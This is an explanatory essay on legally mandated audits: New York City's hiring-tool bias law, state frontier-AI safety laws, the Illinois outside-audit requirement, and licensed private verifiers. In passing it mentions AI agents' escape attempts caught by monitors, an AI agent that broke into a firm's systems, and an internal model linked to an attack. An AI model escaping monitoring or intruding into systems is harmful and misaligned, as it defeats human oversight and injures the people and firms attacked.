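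The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Some may have decided that the law did not cover their tool, and some may have hidden a bad result. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

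The study took place only a few months after enforcement began, and its sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. But a longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. More than 98 per cent of all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of it.

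### How an employer can put itself outside the law

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The employer in the running example interviews everyone whose résumé scores above a cut-off, so it needs an audit. A second employer might use the same tool but weight the score at 30 per cent, a recruiter's opinion at 40 per cent and a phone call at 30 per cent. The law does not cover the second employer, even if the score is just as biased and still costs many women an interview. An employer could also keep relying on the score while describing it internally as one factor among several. Nobody outside the company would see the difference, and the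 employer does not have to report its decision to the city.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists, concludes that industry lobbying helped narrow the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. In an earlier summary of the interviews, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing market that made hiring fairer.

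Wright and colleagues propose basing coverage on what a tool produces. Any system that turned applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer said it used the result. This would cover some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances, but it would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector could tell whether a tool was covered by looking at the software.

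### Why the published results look good

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues doubted that these ratios were typical of hiring tools. In their experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to publish the audit.

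Those clients may have had sound financial reasons for not publishing their audits. A published ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. If an employer thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for not publishing for a year is less than $55,000, even at the top rate for one violation. The law therefore gives employers much more reason to hide an audit if their tool is biased than if it is fair.

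Missing data can also make an audit's results look better than they should. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 15 of them. If all 60 were women, the tool selected 60 of 160 women, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Other splits of the 60 would give higher or lower ratios, and readers cannot tell which is right. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data. The city reasonably bars auditors from filling the gaps by guessing people's sex or race, but this means the reported ratio may be far off.

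Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and vendors. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An employer that rents its tool may be unable to supply the training data or the code, and the vendor, which has no duties under the law, can limit the audit by withholding them.

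### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17.

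The city mostly waited for complaints. Applicants can complain only if they know that a tool assessed them, and they learn this from a notice that non-compliant employers don't send. Enforcement was therefore weakest against the employers that ignored the law most completely. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

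The review made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should help with employers that have clearly broken the law, but it cannot do much about those that have legally arranged to fall outside it.

The law did create a market for bias audits, and it gave researchers more than a hundred of them to study. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether that made its hiring fairer, because no law requires employers to measure bias when people make the decisions instead.

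Illinois regulates AI in hiring more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the state's Human Rights Act has, since January 2026, required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it in ways that discriminate. An employer cannot comply merely by publishing a bad ratio, but someone still has to discover the discrimination.

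### What states require of frontier developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law on the safety of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law.

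| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they used none. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's RAISE Act included yearly outside audits when it was signed, but it was unclear whether agreed amendments would keep them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California's or New York's law, so the amendments evidently removed them.

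New York has at least prepared to enforce what remains of the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law in November, six weeks before it takes effect. A separate state office has opened a register of large frontier developers, so the state will know which companies the law covers. New York City has never had such a register for hiring tools.

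Some people think laws should require only disclosure for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a less convincing one against audits, since a law can require an outside check and leave the methods to the auditor. Disclosure alone would also have missed the discrepancy METR found in Anthropic's August risk report, which appeared only when someone compared the public version with the private one.

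### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act and its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to two state bodies.

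The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, gives more detail on how this would work:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
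- The developer may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
- The report must describe the auditor's methods, the evidence examined, any conflicts of interest and any significant departures from the act.
- The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

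These terms are better than most developers have offered voluntarily. METR got similar access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas refusing it would be illegal in Illinois.

However, the audits confirm only whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer that sets a low standard can therefore pass, as it can under the White House accord. But Illinois requires the developer to publish its framework, so outsiders can at least see that the standard is low. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

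Still, this is a significant change from self-reported compliance, as the law firm Cooley (2026) says. A company that has promised to test every model before release will need to show an auditor the tests.

The penalties look small relative to the companies' revenue. A first violation, such as failing to have the audit, costs at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million each. The act covers only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit might cost $1 million or more. A developer could therefore save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though it would have to explain this to customers and investors. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the Senate's text gives no one else a right to sue over violations.

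Under the act, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The act contains no list of approved auditors and doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits. Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors under a legal mandate, and many of the reports were false.

### Could federal law cancel the state rules?

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override, or pre-empt, state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

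*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws. Neither draft has become law. A federal requirement for two audits a year could be stronger than the Illinois requirement it replaced, but a federal law that blocked state rules without requiring audits would end the Illinois requirement before the first report.

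CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the Justice Department set up the team after an executive order by President Trump. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An executive order does not by itself cancel a state law, so Illinois developers should prepare for audits unless a court or Congress blocks the requirement.

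### Private verifiers with a government licence

A different proposal would have the state license private bodies to check AI models and reward companies that pass. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. In its original form, the attorney general would designate private organisations to set safety requirements and certify models against them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if someone later sued over an injury or damaged property.

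The three parts depend on one another. The licence is meant to keep out incompetent or dishonest verifiers. The audit shows whether the developer meets the verifier's requirements, which could be stricter than the developer's own framework. The legal protection gives the developer a reason to apply.

Supporters point out that legislators cannot rewrite a statute every time a new model appears, while a specialist verifier could update its tests in weeks. A verifier could also pay higher salaries than a government office can. Because it would set its own requirements for companies, its certificate might be better evidence of safety than an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company kept its own promises.

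The main objection is that competition between verifiers could lower standards. Suppose one verifier requires a developer's monitor to catch 90 per cent of its agents' escape attempts, and another requires 70 per cent. A developer whose monitor catches 75 per cent will go to the second, because its certificate gives the same protection in court. The first verifier then has to relax its standard or lose clients. Plants in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors for a similar reason, even though the regulator there could strike auditors off.

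The state could set a minimum standard, re-test a sample of certified models and revoke the licences of lax verifiers. To do this well, it would need many of the experts the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary, though probably fewer than if it examined every model itself. The idea may therefore still be worth trying, provided legislators pay for the supervision.

The legal protection also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. The small software firm in the earlier example lost $2 million when an AI agent broke into its systems. If a certificate were a complete defence, the firm would recover nothing, even if the verifier had been careless. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the firm could still prove otherwise. To do that, it would need access to the verifier's evidence.

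The act California passed in September 2026 creates a similar scheme but does not require anyone to hire a verifier, so it resembles accreditation more than a mandate. It could help buyers recognise competent verifiers, as ANAB's mark does for ISO 42001, but a developer that expects to fail can choose not to hire one.

### Financial auditing and the EU

Public companies in the United States have needed outside audits since the 1930s, so Enron had a legally required audit every year until it collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly strengthened the supervision around this requirement. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, now hires the auditor. Senior executives must certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The act also created an oversight board, the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms and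 can fine or ban them.

Even so, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for some part of their opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in 2023. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A weak audit also doesn't mean the accounts were false. But financial auditors have had detailed standards for decades, while AI auditors have very few. Without inspections, a large share of poor AI audits would probably go unnoticed.

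The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a yearly outside audit. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators in many cases but allows exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

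Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission's experts also wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract. These powers are only a few months old, and they will do little if the Commission seldom uses them.

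### Which gaps a mandate closes

A law that merely requires an audit can be relied on only to give companies that it clearly covers, and that intend to comply, a reason to hire an auditor. This could matter a good deal for frontier developers, because there are few of them, their revenue and computing power largely determine whether the law applies, and a missing report would be obvious. New York City, by contrast, has to watch thousands of employers, each of which can argue that its tool is only one factor among several.

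The other gaps need their own remedies:

| Gap | What a bare duty changes | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies claim to be exempt | Nothing | Coverage based on what the system does, and a public register |
| Bad results stay hidden | Little, if publishing is riskier than a fine | Filing every audit with a regulator, and inspections |
| The auditor sees too little | Nothing | A legal right of access that also binds vendors |
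| The auditor wants the next contract | Little | Assigned auditors, repeat checks and the power to ban auditors |
| Nobody repairs the fault | Nothing | A minimum standard, or a regulator that can order repairs |

Access rights are probably the easiest of these to write into law, and the Illinois Senate's text shows how. Supervising auditors is harder because someone has to pay for it and there are few experts to hire. Before any of these laws took effect, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommended formally evaluating algorithmic auditors and possibly accrediting them. It also called for mandatory disclosure of the main audit findings so that other specialists could review them. New York City requires disclosure of only a numerical summary, and Illinois lets the developer redact the report.

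A weak mandate can also do harm, because a legally required audit looks more official than a voluntary one. When Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. An applicant who believed the coverage might trust a tool even though the employer had lawfully published its impact ratio of 0.75 and left the tool unchanged.
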